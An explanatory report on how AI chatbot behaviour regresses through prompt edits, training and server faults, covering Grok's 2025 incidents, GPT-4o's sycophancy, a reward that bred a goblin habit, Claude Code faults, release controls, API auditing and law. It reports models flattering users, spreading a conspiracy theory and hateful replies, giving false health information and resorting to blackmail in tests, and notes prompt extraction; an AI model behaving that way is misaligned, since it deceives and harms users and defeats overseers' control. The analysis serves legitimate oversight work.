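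Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single token, KL(P ‖ Q) is the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all possible next tokens, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) points out that the old and new models start with the same weights, so at first they differ only in their input.

Suppose a chatbot tends to open its replies with "Great question", and its operator has added a prompt that discourages flattery. To keep the sums short, the reply can begin with only two tokens, "Great" or "The". (The numbers are invented.)

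| Model | "Great" | "The" | KL from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with the prompt (the target) | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| New model before training, no prompt | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.551 |
| New model partway through | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.037 |
| New model at the end | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |

The figure in the second row is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.6) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.4). Once it reaches zero, the operator can delete the prompt and the flattery will stay rare.

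This version of the loss penalizes rare bad tokens only lightly. If the prompted model gives an insult a probability of 0.0001 and the new model gives it 0.01, insults are a hundred times as likely, but the divergence is only about 0.0095. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses the reverse divergence, KL(Q ‖ P), which is about 0.036 in this example, nearly four times as large. The new model also generates the training replies itself, without the prompt, and learns to match the prompted model's probabilities at each token. This suits a chatbot, which has to continue from its own text, including its mistakes.

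*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) describes a compromise in which a model converts a prompt into a few special tokens. This avoids a separate training run for each prompt, but the tokens must still accompany every request, so a later release could drop them just as it could drop a sentence from a prompt.

### What distillation leaves open

Context distillation copies the prompt's faults along with its benefits. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) notes that the distilled model can do no better than the old model with the prompt. The training may also make the model's replies less varied. If Anthropic had distilled its 25-word limit into Claude's weights in April 2026, it could not have removed the limit four days later by deleting a line from the prompt.

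Averaging the divergence over all training conversations is another weakness. If hostile threads make up one in 10,000 of those conversations, even an enormous divergence of 5 on them adds only 0.0005 to the average. A company that cares about such threads has to include far more of them in training than its users would produce.

For Grok, the biggest gap is that the loss covers only replies written without a system prompt. It fixes p(·|x; θ′) and leaves p(·|s′, x; θ′) alone, where s′ is some other prompt that turns up later. In both May and July, the trouble was an added instruction. A deleted one would have been a much better case for distillation. To protect against added text, a company would have to include bad prompts s′ in the training itself, for instance by minimising

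average over x and s′ of KL( p(·|s, x; θ) ‖ p(·|s′, x; θ′) )

The new model would then learn to answer as if it had read the good prompt even when it has read a bad one. That goes against the instruction hierarchy, so the company has to decide which instructions the model should resist.

### Training on a written specification

Companies now write those decisions down at length, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in a constitution for Claude. Each company uses its document mainly during training, so it doesn't work like a system prompt.

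OpenAI described one way of doing this, called deliberative alignment, in December 2024. The model receives a request and the relevant rules, reasons about how the rules apply, and answers. Another model, also given the rules, scores the results. OpenAI then trains the model on the high-scoring examples with the rules removed from the prompt, which is a form of context distillation with the specification as s. The last step is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. A judge with access to the rules assigns the reward.

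The advantage of a principle over a list of banned phrases is that a model may apply it to a case nobody wrote down. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, gives this as an aim of the latest revision, which organises the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. How well this approach works depends on the examples. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. That seems a serious weakness for preventing failures like Grok's, because "match the tone of the post" looks like an ordinary instruction unless the post is hateful.

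### Limits that no operator may override

The Model Spec ranks its rules by who can change them. Root-level rules rank highest, and developers, users and even OpenAI's system messages cannot override them. Other rules are defaults. A user can explicitly override a user-level principle, and even a hint from context can override a guideline. Mowshowitz compared the new version with the old and found the order of authority essentially unchanged, with the Spec still the only source of root-level rules. The revision did move one rule, on controlling the side effects of a model's actions, from root level to user level.

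OpenAI (2025) listed preventing serious harm and protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among the goals of the Spec's October 2025 version. That version's ban on hateful content directed at protected groups was a root-level rule.

The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 has a short list of hard constraints. Claude must never help anyone build weapons capable of mass casualties, for example, or produce sexual material involving children. It leaves most other matters to Claude's judgment, but it also protects users from operators. An operator may give Claude a persona or restrict its topics, but may not use Claude to give users false information that could deceive them, or to demean them in ways they would not want.

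Here is how these rules would apply to Grok's instructions, taking the May wording from Grok's own unreliable account.

| Instruction | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| May: treat "white genocide" as real, even in unrelated answers | Unclear, since a developer may request a perspective but the model should be honest | Prohibited if it deceives users |
| July: match the tone of a post | Instruction allowed, hateful replies barred | Instruction allowed, hateful replies left to judgment about harm |

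The May instruction is the harder case for OpenAI's rules. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model may argue from one viewpoint if a user or developer explicitly requests it, but it should not guess that they want this. Debating apps and newspapers with an editorial line need this permission, but it makes the point at which a political instruction goes too far harder to identify. Repeatedly changing the subject to South Africa is mostly a nuisance, and no root-level rule addresses it. Honesty is the better ground for refusing, since the instruction presented a conspiracy theory as fact.

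In July, the instructions looked harmless but produced harmful replies, so a check of the instructions alone would have let all eleven through. A model trained to apply the ban to its own replies could have matched the tone of a football thread, then stopped doing so when the thread turned to Jewish surnames. The strongest argument for weight-level limits in the Grok cases is that the company doesn't have to foresee which harmless-looking instruction will cause trouble.

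Such a limit also has to bind the company that trained the model. xAI both made Grok and operated the reply bot, so a rule that restrained only outside developers would have done nothing. No rule in the weights could stop an owner from training a different model. Musk's remedy for Grok in July was a new foundation model, and a new model can have whatever slant its maker rewards. A slant in the weights would also be harder for outsiders to find than a line in a published prompt.

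### How well do models keep the limits?

The evidence is mixed. Most of the models that Modi, Menz and colleagues tested gave false health information whenever the operator's instructions required it, while several newer models almost never resorted to blackmail, even with permissive instructions. These results suggest improvement but don't establish a trend, because the tests measured different behaviours.

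A written limit is also only a target. In March 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests that measure how closely OpenAI's models follow its Model Spec. In October, OpenAI acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, as Newsroom America reports. The most important test for Grok's case would keep the weights fixed, add innocent-looking instructions such as xAI's, and run the bot on hostile threads.

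Even a good score may not be enough for a bot with a large audience. As a hypothetical example, if a limit fails once in 10,000 hostile threads and the bot answers 50,000 of them in a week, about five replies will break it. The public would still see those replies, though this would be far better than what happened on 8 July 2025.

### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

Training can also cause the regression. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. The model praised poor ideas, and OpenAI later admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

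The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data and better use of memory. It also added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the favourable results of its other evaluations and a user trial.

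OpenAI first edited the prompt, late on Sunday 27 April. Willison's comparison of the two versions shows that the old prompt told ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", while the new one told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". The deleted line closely resembles the instruction about tone that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour ten weeks later. Matching the user's tone encouraged flattery in ChatGPT, which mostly talks to one person in private, whereas Grok was matching the tone of strangers on X who wanted it to praise Hitler.

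The prompt edit limited the damage quickly but left the new weights in place, so on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous model. A rollback is the fastest weight-level fix because it needs no training. But it also undoes any improvements from the update, and it only works if an earlier version lacks the fault. xAI could not have rolled back its weights in July 2025 if, as it said, they had not changed.

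### Goblins

Removing a trained habit takes longer when several generations of a model have it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%.

The cause was a reward for "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language, which the reward was meant to encourage. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the reward scored answers that mentioned creatures higher than answers to the same problem that didn't. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

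The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI thinks that some of the rewarded replies then became training examples, which strengthened the habit. The effect was much like context distillation, which deliberately moves behaviour from a prompt into the weights, except that it was accidental. A company that trains a model to resist one kind of system prompt should therefore expect the model's behaviour to change under other prompts too.

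OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt telling GPT-5.5 not to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo reported that the line appeared twice in the prompt.

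This fix is easy to undo. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the goblin lines, for people who want the creatures back. Removing those lines is harmless, but a line that suppressed something dangerous would be just as easy to remove.

### When the prompt covers for the weights

Anthropic's published prompts contain similar lines. The May 2025 prompt for Claude 4 included an instruction never to begin a reply by calling the user's question good, great or fascinating. A company presumably writes such a line because the model would otherwise do this too often. These prompts don't apply to the API, so developers who used Claude 4 there without adding a similar instruction got a model that still had the habit.

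A system prompt line is a reasonable way to deal with flattery. It uses a few tokens, takes effect at once, and the company can delete it if it causes trouble. xAI used one to tell Grok 4 not to look up Musk's opinions while the company worked on the model. But a temporary line can become permanent because it works, and years later nobody may remember what it was suppressing. Anthropic's engineers made a similar mistake when they removed a workaround from their sampler without knowing everything it was hiding.

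Training would not have repaired that sampler, which could delete the most probable token. A company could in theory train the model to rank the right token second, but the model would then give wrong answers on every server that worked properly. Misrouted requests and deleted reasoning are also faults in what runs the model or what it receives. Better training would not restore missing context, though it might help a model perform better without it.

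### Why operators need obedient models

A model that resisted every strange instruction would be of little use to its business customers. A language school may want a chatbot to make grammatical mistakes for students to correct. A game studio may want a villain who lies, and a bank may want its assistant to discuss only banking. Some of these instructions look as odd out of context as the ones that caused trouble at xAI.

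Bad instructions are also rare, so they are hard to single out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one system prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and that a model judges both harmful and harmless prompts correctly 99% of the time. Among 10,000 prompts, it would almost certainly resist the harmful one, but it would also resist about 100 harmless ones, so only about 1% of its refusals would be justified. Judging the replies helps, because a model can follow the villain's script and still refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent. This favours narrow limits on severe harm over a general suspicion of operators.

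### Election answers and the developer's interface

Some protections exist only in certain products, which makes it hard to tell which ones users have. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven AI services on common questions from voters. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

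NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that part of the test had used the developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web interface.

Companies had given a similar answer in 2024, after a test of election answers through APIs. Representatives of Meta and Google said they expected their consumer chatbots to best reflect their work on voter information, according to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Anthropic's Alex Sanderford said the company would bring its election safeguards to the Claude chatbot first and hoped to improve the API version later.

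The explanation is plausible because accurate election answers depend on more than the weights. A model's training data ends at a fixed date, so its weights can't include a polling place change from last week. Anthropic relies on web search for such facts. When it tested whether Claude would search, using more than 600 versions of its questions about the midterms, Claude searched on over 90% of them. The tendency to search can be in the weights, but a model can't search in a product where the developer has not turned search on.

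But the nonprofit's reply suggests that Claude did not do clearly better on the web, as it should have if the interface were the main cause. The web version could still fail for other reasons, such as outdated pages in the search results. Gardner's summary does not give separate figures for the two interfaces, so it is not enough to determine how many of Claude's errors came from missing safeguards.

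## Can testing, release controls and outside scrutiny catch a bad change?

Testing, release controls and outside scrutiny can catch many bad changes, but each works only on certain kinds. Simply comparing two texts would probably have stopped Grok's July 2025 failure before release, but a benchmark of ordinary size had almost no chance of detecting Claude's routing fault in its first weeks.

### How many questions a test needs

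Suppose a model normally answers 70% of test questions correctly, and a fault lowers this to 50% on the requests it affects. If the fault affected 0.8% of requests, as Anthropic's routing fault at first did for Sonnet 4, the average score would fall by 0.8% of 20 points, or 0.16 points.

A tester has to distinguish that drop from chance. A common standard is a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, which statisticians call 80% power. If the tester puts one set of independent questions to the old system and another to the new one, each set needs about

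n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / d²

questions, where p is the normal accuracy, d is the drop, and 7.85 comes from the two error rates. With p = 0.7 and d = 0.0016, n is about 1.3 million. In the worst hour, when the fault affected 16% of requests, the drop would have been 3.2 points and about 3,200 questions would have been enough. But Anthropic would have had to send them through the live router during that hour.

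A paired test needs fewer questions because it gives both versions the same ones and compares the results question by question, so neither version gets an easier set. In the formula, the share of questions that exactly one version gets right replaces 2p(1 − p). That share would be 42% if the two versions' results were unrelated, but it is usually much lower because both answer the same questions.

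| Comparison | Questions only one version gets right | Needed for a fault in 0.8% of requests | Needed for a fault in 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions for each version | 42% | 1.3 million | 3,200 |
| Same questions, some random variation | 10% (assumed) | 310,000 | 770 |
| Same questions, no random variation | 0.16% or 3.2% | 5,000 | 250 |

The bottom row holds only if the model always gives the same answer to the same question and the fault only turns right answers into wrong ones. Thinking Machines met the first condition by keeping the order of addition fixed, which made the model somewhat slower.

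A targeted check can require even less testing. An engineer who suspects the router can send short requests and record which type of server handles each one. If 0.8% go to the wrong type, 373 independent requests have a 95% chance of including at least one misrouted request. But the engineer has to think of this check in advance, and it would not have found the Thai characters.

A test can't catch a fault it doesn't trigger, however many questions it includes. It may miss the fault, for example, because it bypasses the router or always starts a new Claude Code session. A company therefore has to run some of its tests on the product its customers use, through the same router and harness, and in the messy states customers leave it in.

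### What each release control would have caught

Companies can also control how a change gets into the product. This table applies seven such controls to the documented failures.

| Control | Would probably have caught or limited | Would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Review that one person cannot bypass | Grok, May 2025, if a lone employee made the edit | Claude Code's deletion bug |
| Versioned prompts | Nothing in advance, but a quicker diagnosis of Grok in May | Claude's server faults |
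| Test of the fully assembled prompt | Grok, July 2025 | Claude Code's length limit |
| Ablation of each line | Claude Code's length limit | Claude's routing fault |
| Release to a small group first | Grok, July 2025, by reducing the number of hateful replies | Claude's server faults |
| Waiting period before full release | Claude Code's deletion bug | Claude's routing fault |
| Fast rollback | Nothing in advance, but a shorter failure in most cases | Faults that nobody has noticed |

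Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 got around xAI's review. A stronger review process would have the production servers reject any prompt without two recorded approvals. An owner could still order both approvals, and the public would then depend on an employee to report the order. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which compares nine AI companies, scored xAI's whistleblowing policy at 1.0 out of 10, against 5.4 to 5.7 for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. xAI has published no whistleblowing policy, so its internal arrangements may be better than the score suggests.

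Reviewers also have to recognise the fault when they see it. The Claude Code deletion bug passed several human and automated reviews, and the instruction to "reflect the tone of the post" would not alarm most people.

A version history of the system prompt records what changed, when, and who changed it. If a chatbot starts giving strange replies, an engineer can then run yesterday's prompt and today's on the same question. But the history has to cover everything that adds text to the prompt. When Grok failed in July 2025, a history of its prompt file would have shown nothing unusual that night, because the retired instructions came from other code.

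The most useful control for that failure is a program that assembles the prompt by the same steps as the live product, using a fixed date and a sample thread, and compares the result with the last approved text. This would have revealed the eleven extra instructions before Grok wrote any replies. The comparison takes almost no compute because it doesn't need to run the model.

A company can extend this comparison to the whole conversation. For Claude Code, a test could simulate an idle hour, continue for several turns, and check that the harness still sent all the reasoning it should. This would have exposed the deletion bug on the second turn after the break. But a comparison doesn't measure whether an approved line is a good one, so it wouldn't have caught the 25-word limit.

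**Ablation**, or removing lines one at a time, found the harm from that limit, but after the release. By the formula above, detecting a three-point drop from 70% takes about 3,700 independent questions per version. A prompt with 50 lines has 51 versions to test, which requires nearly 190,000 answers. Testing only the changed lines requires far fewer, but it can miss an old line that becomes harmful in combination with a new one.

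Releasing a change to a small group first is better at catching frequent, obvious failures than rare or subtle ones. Anthropic already did this in 2025, and it caught none of the three server faults. If 1% of traffic gets the new version and a fault affects 0.8% of that traffic, only eight requests in 100,000 are bad. On 7 July, xAI could have used its new code for one thread in 100, which would have produced about a hundredth as many hateful replies, though its engineers might also have taken longer to notice them.

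A waiting period after a limited release can reveal faults that take time to appear. Within a day or two, many programmers would have left a Claude Code session over lunch and returned to find that it kept losing its reasoning. Someone still has to watch a measurement that the fault affects. In this case, the share of text that the servers read from the cache should have fallen, and that is easier to track than code quality.

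Waiting does little if the tests aren't sensitive enough to detect the fault. Anthropic tested the length limit internally for several weeks and found no problem. Waiting also doesn't help when a later change makes an existing fault worse. The routing fault had been misdirecting a few requests for 24 days when the load-balancing change sent far more to the wrong servers.

Fast rollback limits the harm once someone notices it. On 8 July, xAI took at least three hours to disable Grok's reply bot after its engineers first saw the bad posts. Claude Code is harder to roll back than a bot because part of it runs on customers' computers. Anthropic fixed the deletion bug in version 2.1.101, but each customer got the fix only when their copy updated.

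A rollback may also be narrower than users assume. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in Claude Code's prompt after Anthropic had announced the removal of the 25-word limit. The user quoted wording such as "short and concise", not the limit itself, so they may have found other lines that Anthropic had never said it would remove.

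### Anthropic's rules of April 2026

After the Claude Code failures, Anthropic adopted several of these controls. It now promises to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. Changes that could make the model less intelligent also get a waiting period, a wider set of evaluations and a gradual release. More of its staff will use the exact version that customers have.

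These rules would have helped most with the length limit. The wider evaluations might have caught it before release, and a separate rule limiting each model-specific change to its intended model would have kept it from affecting the two older ones. Anthropic put that rule in its CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads when it works on a project. People and AI agents can overlook such guidance, and a check in the release software would be harder to ignore.

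The waiting period applies only if someone recognises that a change is risky. Lowering the default effort obviously traded quality for speed, so it would qualify. The deletion bug began as an efficiency measure whose designers may not have expected any loss of quality.

All this slows down changes, and speed is one of the main reasons for using a system prompt. OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt within hours on a Sunday night to reduce flattery, and a three-day waiting period would have prolonged the problem. A company could let engineers restore a recently tested prompt immediately and require the full process for new text. An emergency edit such as OpenAI's contains new text, so it would still need an exception. That exception would require a second person's approval and a full test afterwards, but people could still use it to get around the rules.

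More evaluations also mean more false alarms. If a company runs 20 independent evaluations and investigates every result that is significant at the usual 5% level, a harmless change has a 64% chance of triggering at least one investigation (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The company can require stronger evidence from each evaluation, but then it needs more questions to detect a drop of the same size. Repeating only the suspicious evaluations with new questions is probably a better use of computing power.

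### What published prompts can reveal

Publishing system prompts lets outsiders look for bad changes too. The New York Times could run Grok with different versions of its prompt because xAI had published them with dates. Anthropic's archive also lets outsiders compare versions. Neumann and colleagues found that, within months, Claude's instructions on creative writing went from permitting some sexual or violent content to prohibiting graphic examples. A user who saw only the new refusals might have thought the model itself had changed.

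Publishing a system prompt helps outsiders catch a bad change only if the model receives the same text, and in July 2025 Grok received text that differed from the published prompt. Willison argued that month that xAI's public prompt repository should update automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. If xAI's account of the unauthorised edit in May is right, automatic updates would have exposed that edit, because it changed the prompt file. To expose the July failure, xAI would have had to publish the final prompt, including everything its code added.

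xAI has since let the repository go stale. In September 2026, the GitHub page of SpaceXAI, as the company is now called, gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to Grok's prompts. The company had updated several of its other repositories in August and September. The Future of Life Institute dates the last update to December 2025, but GitHub's own record is better evidence, and on either date the prompts were at least eight months old.

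During that time, in July 2026, SpaceXAI released a new model, Grok 4.5. Forkast's *SpaceXAI ships Grok 4.5* reports that it came without a model card, the document in which a company usually describes a model's testing. The repository probably no longer shows what Grok is told, since it seems unlikely that Grok 4.5 runs on a prompt from 2025. DiResta had warned in May 2025 that publication might end quickly if it embarrassed Musk. Publication continued through the embarrassment of July 2025 and lapsed later, and the company has not explained why.

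Few other companies publish anything comparable. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's index, only Anthropic and xAI got any credit for openness about system prompts. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, so he apparently no longer counted xAI. OpenAI publishes the instructions for Codex but not for ChatGPT. Anthropic's archive leaves out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use.

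Users can try to extract an unpublished prompt from a chatbot, but they can't be sure that the text they get is the real prompt. In July 2025 someone obtained what looked like the prompt for Grok 4 Heavy. Willison pointed out that the model might have searched the web and found the prompt for ordinary Grok 4 instead.

Companies have some good reasons to keep system prompts secret. Neumann and colleagues note that secrecy protects proprietary methods and makes it harder for attackers to study a prompt and get around it. Their survey of 109 people found overwhelming support for transparency about system prompts. Participants cared most about privacy and freedom from bias, and they wanted more control over some parts of the chatbot's behaviour than others. The sample is small, and people who say they want to see a prompt may never read one, but the New York Times replay needed only a few interested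 reporters.

DiResta also proposed that companies disclose when they manually adjust a model in response to the news, a regulator or an executive's decision, and that they keep audit trails of its outputs. These measures would help where a prompt alone does not. An audit trail would have helped researchers after July 2025, when they could no longer count Grok's worst posts because xAI had deleted many of them.

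### Testing an API from the outside

Developers who pay for a model through an API can use statistical tests to check whether they are getting that model. These tests are meant to catch fraud. A company that hosts an open-weight model could save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model and charging for the advertised one.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that uses only the text of the replies. The tester runs the advertised model on their own computer and measures how surprising each reply is to it. A token's surprisal s is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. If H is the surprisal the model expects at that position and σ² is its variance, the score for a reply is

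z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

with both sums over all its tokens. Take a reply of 100 tokens with a variance of 1 at each position, so the divisor is 10. If its total surprisal is 35 above the expected amount, z is 3.5.

An honest host may use a different temperature or add its own system prompt, which makes all its replies somewhat more or less surprising. The test first adjusts for this by choosing the temperature at which the batch's scores sum to roughly zero. It then flags the service if more replies still score above 3 than an honest host's settings would produce.

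In trials with 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 apparently honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When another model wrote 10% of the replies, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and needed a few minutes of computing on a graphics chip. But the result can depend on who serves the substitute. With requests like an ordinary user's, the test caught an older version of Qwen from one provider 69% of the time when that model wrote 10% of the replies. When the same version came from the developer's own platform, the test never caught it at 10% of the replies and caught it only 7% of the time at 25%.

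This test would do little to catch the failures at xAI and Anthropic. It treats a changed system prompt as legitimate, and its temperature adjustment removes much of the effect that an edit has on every reply. At the routing fault's initial rate, a batch of 200 requests would include only one or two misrouted ones. The tester also needs the model's weights, which Anthropic does not release.

The two purposes conflict. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which presents a similar test of companies that resell access to models, warns that a new system prompt or sampling setting can make an honest service look fraudulent. A fraud test therefore has to ignore such changes, which makes it less able to detect fraud. *API-TAIL* reports that an earlier test, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), detected none of the 10% substitutions once it had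 to tolerate the same range of honest settings. In its original trials, that test had beaten two alternatives at detecting a four-bit copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B.

A customer worried about regressions wants to notice the changes that a fraud test ignores, so they would do better to save a set of their own prompts, send them every week, and compare the replies with earlier ones. This works on any model, but it will not identify the cause of a change, and some of the changes it flags will be harmless. The prompts should look like ordinary use. The rank-based paper points out that a dishonest company could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the real model. An honest company that handles unusual requests differently could also mislead a tester.

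### User complaints as a measurement

Users noticed most of these failures before the companies understood them. Together, users try far more situations than any test suite covers, such as returning to a session after an hour away. But their reports are noisy, and Anthropic twice struggled to distinguish reports of these failures from the usual complaints.

Complaints become much more informative if the company records which server and software version produced each reply. In the routing example, with the same assumed accuracies, suppose users complain about a fixed share of wrong answers. The long-context servers handle 0.8% of requests, so about 80 of every 10,000 complaints would concern them if they were as accurate as the others. With the fault, about 133 would. Chance would typically change the count by only about nine, and by less if the company counts each user once. Ten thousand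 complaints could therefore reveal a fault that takes 1.3 million ordinary test questions to find, and engineers would not have to read anyone's conversation.

Some users can't complain because they never see the output. A commenter quoted by InfoQ said that in an automated process, a decline in quality stays "silent until 3 tasks downstream". Users on Reddit had noticed that Claude Code passed tasks to Haiku, a cheaper Claude model, more often than they expected, and that only Claude Code's detailed logs showed this.

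Better notices from the company would help users connect a decline with its cause. Another commenter objected that Anthropic had published benchmark results with one system prompt and then changed it, and asked the company to at least announce such changes. Anthropic had already opened an account on X, @ClaudeDevs, to explain its product decisions, and had promised to share the same updates on GitHub. These updates are useful, but they don't commit the company to announcing every edit.

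Bug bounty programs mostly exclude reports of problems with a chatbot's behaviour. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI pays for reports of conventional security flaws but explicitly rules out problems with a model's behaviour. OpenAI's program for GPT-5.5 covered only biological risks.

### Do any laws cover a prompt edit or a server fault?

The new AI laws mostly regulate models and catastrophic harm, so they hardly touch the changes behind these failures.

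In the European Union, companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute quotes Measure 7.1 of the code, under which signatories describe in a Model Report how they intend a model to operate, and include its system prompt. But the copy in the report can't reveal later edits to the prompt, or server faults, which don't change the prompt.

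The Act itself also requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A lawyer might argue that Grok's antisemitic posts breached those laws, but Claude's broken code clearly doesn't fit any of these categories.

Turkey blocked some of Grok's content in July 2025, and Poland promised to complain to the European Commission. The block and the promised complaint concerned Grok's posts more than xAI's release process.

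California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). On any natural reading, editing a prompt or repairing a router does not modify the model. The Future of Life Institute lists laws in New York and Illinois as having the same condition.

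SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", normally within 15 days. California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) refers to unauthorized access to, or modification of, a model's weights, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that such tampering must also cause serious harm. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" for Grok's replies in May 2025, but its statement concerned a prompt rather than the model's weights.

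The other incidents on the list are a catastrophic risk that actually happens, a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. According to Goodwin, a risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously hurt over 50 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. An edited prompt could in theory lead to harm on that scale, and the law might then apply because of the harm, but the Grok and Claude failures were all far less serious.

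US federal purchasing rules address the Grok cases more closely, but they cover only chatbots that the government buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB), carries out an executive order that requires these models to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order lets a vendor show that it complies by disclosing its system prompt, among other documents. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) turned the memorandum into mandatory rules for its own contracts.

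According to the law firm Crowell's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, agencies must give employees a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. If an edit made an agency's chatbot promote a conspiracy theory, an employee could report it and the agency could demand a correction. But a prompt that the vendor disclosed when it won the contract would not help much unless the contract also required notice of later edits.

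The memorandum expires in December 2027. It would not have applied to Grok's replies to the public on X. A server fault that only made answers worse would fall under whatever quality terms the agency had negotiated.
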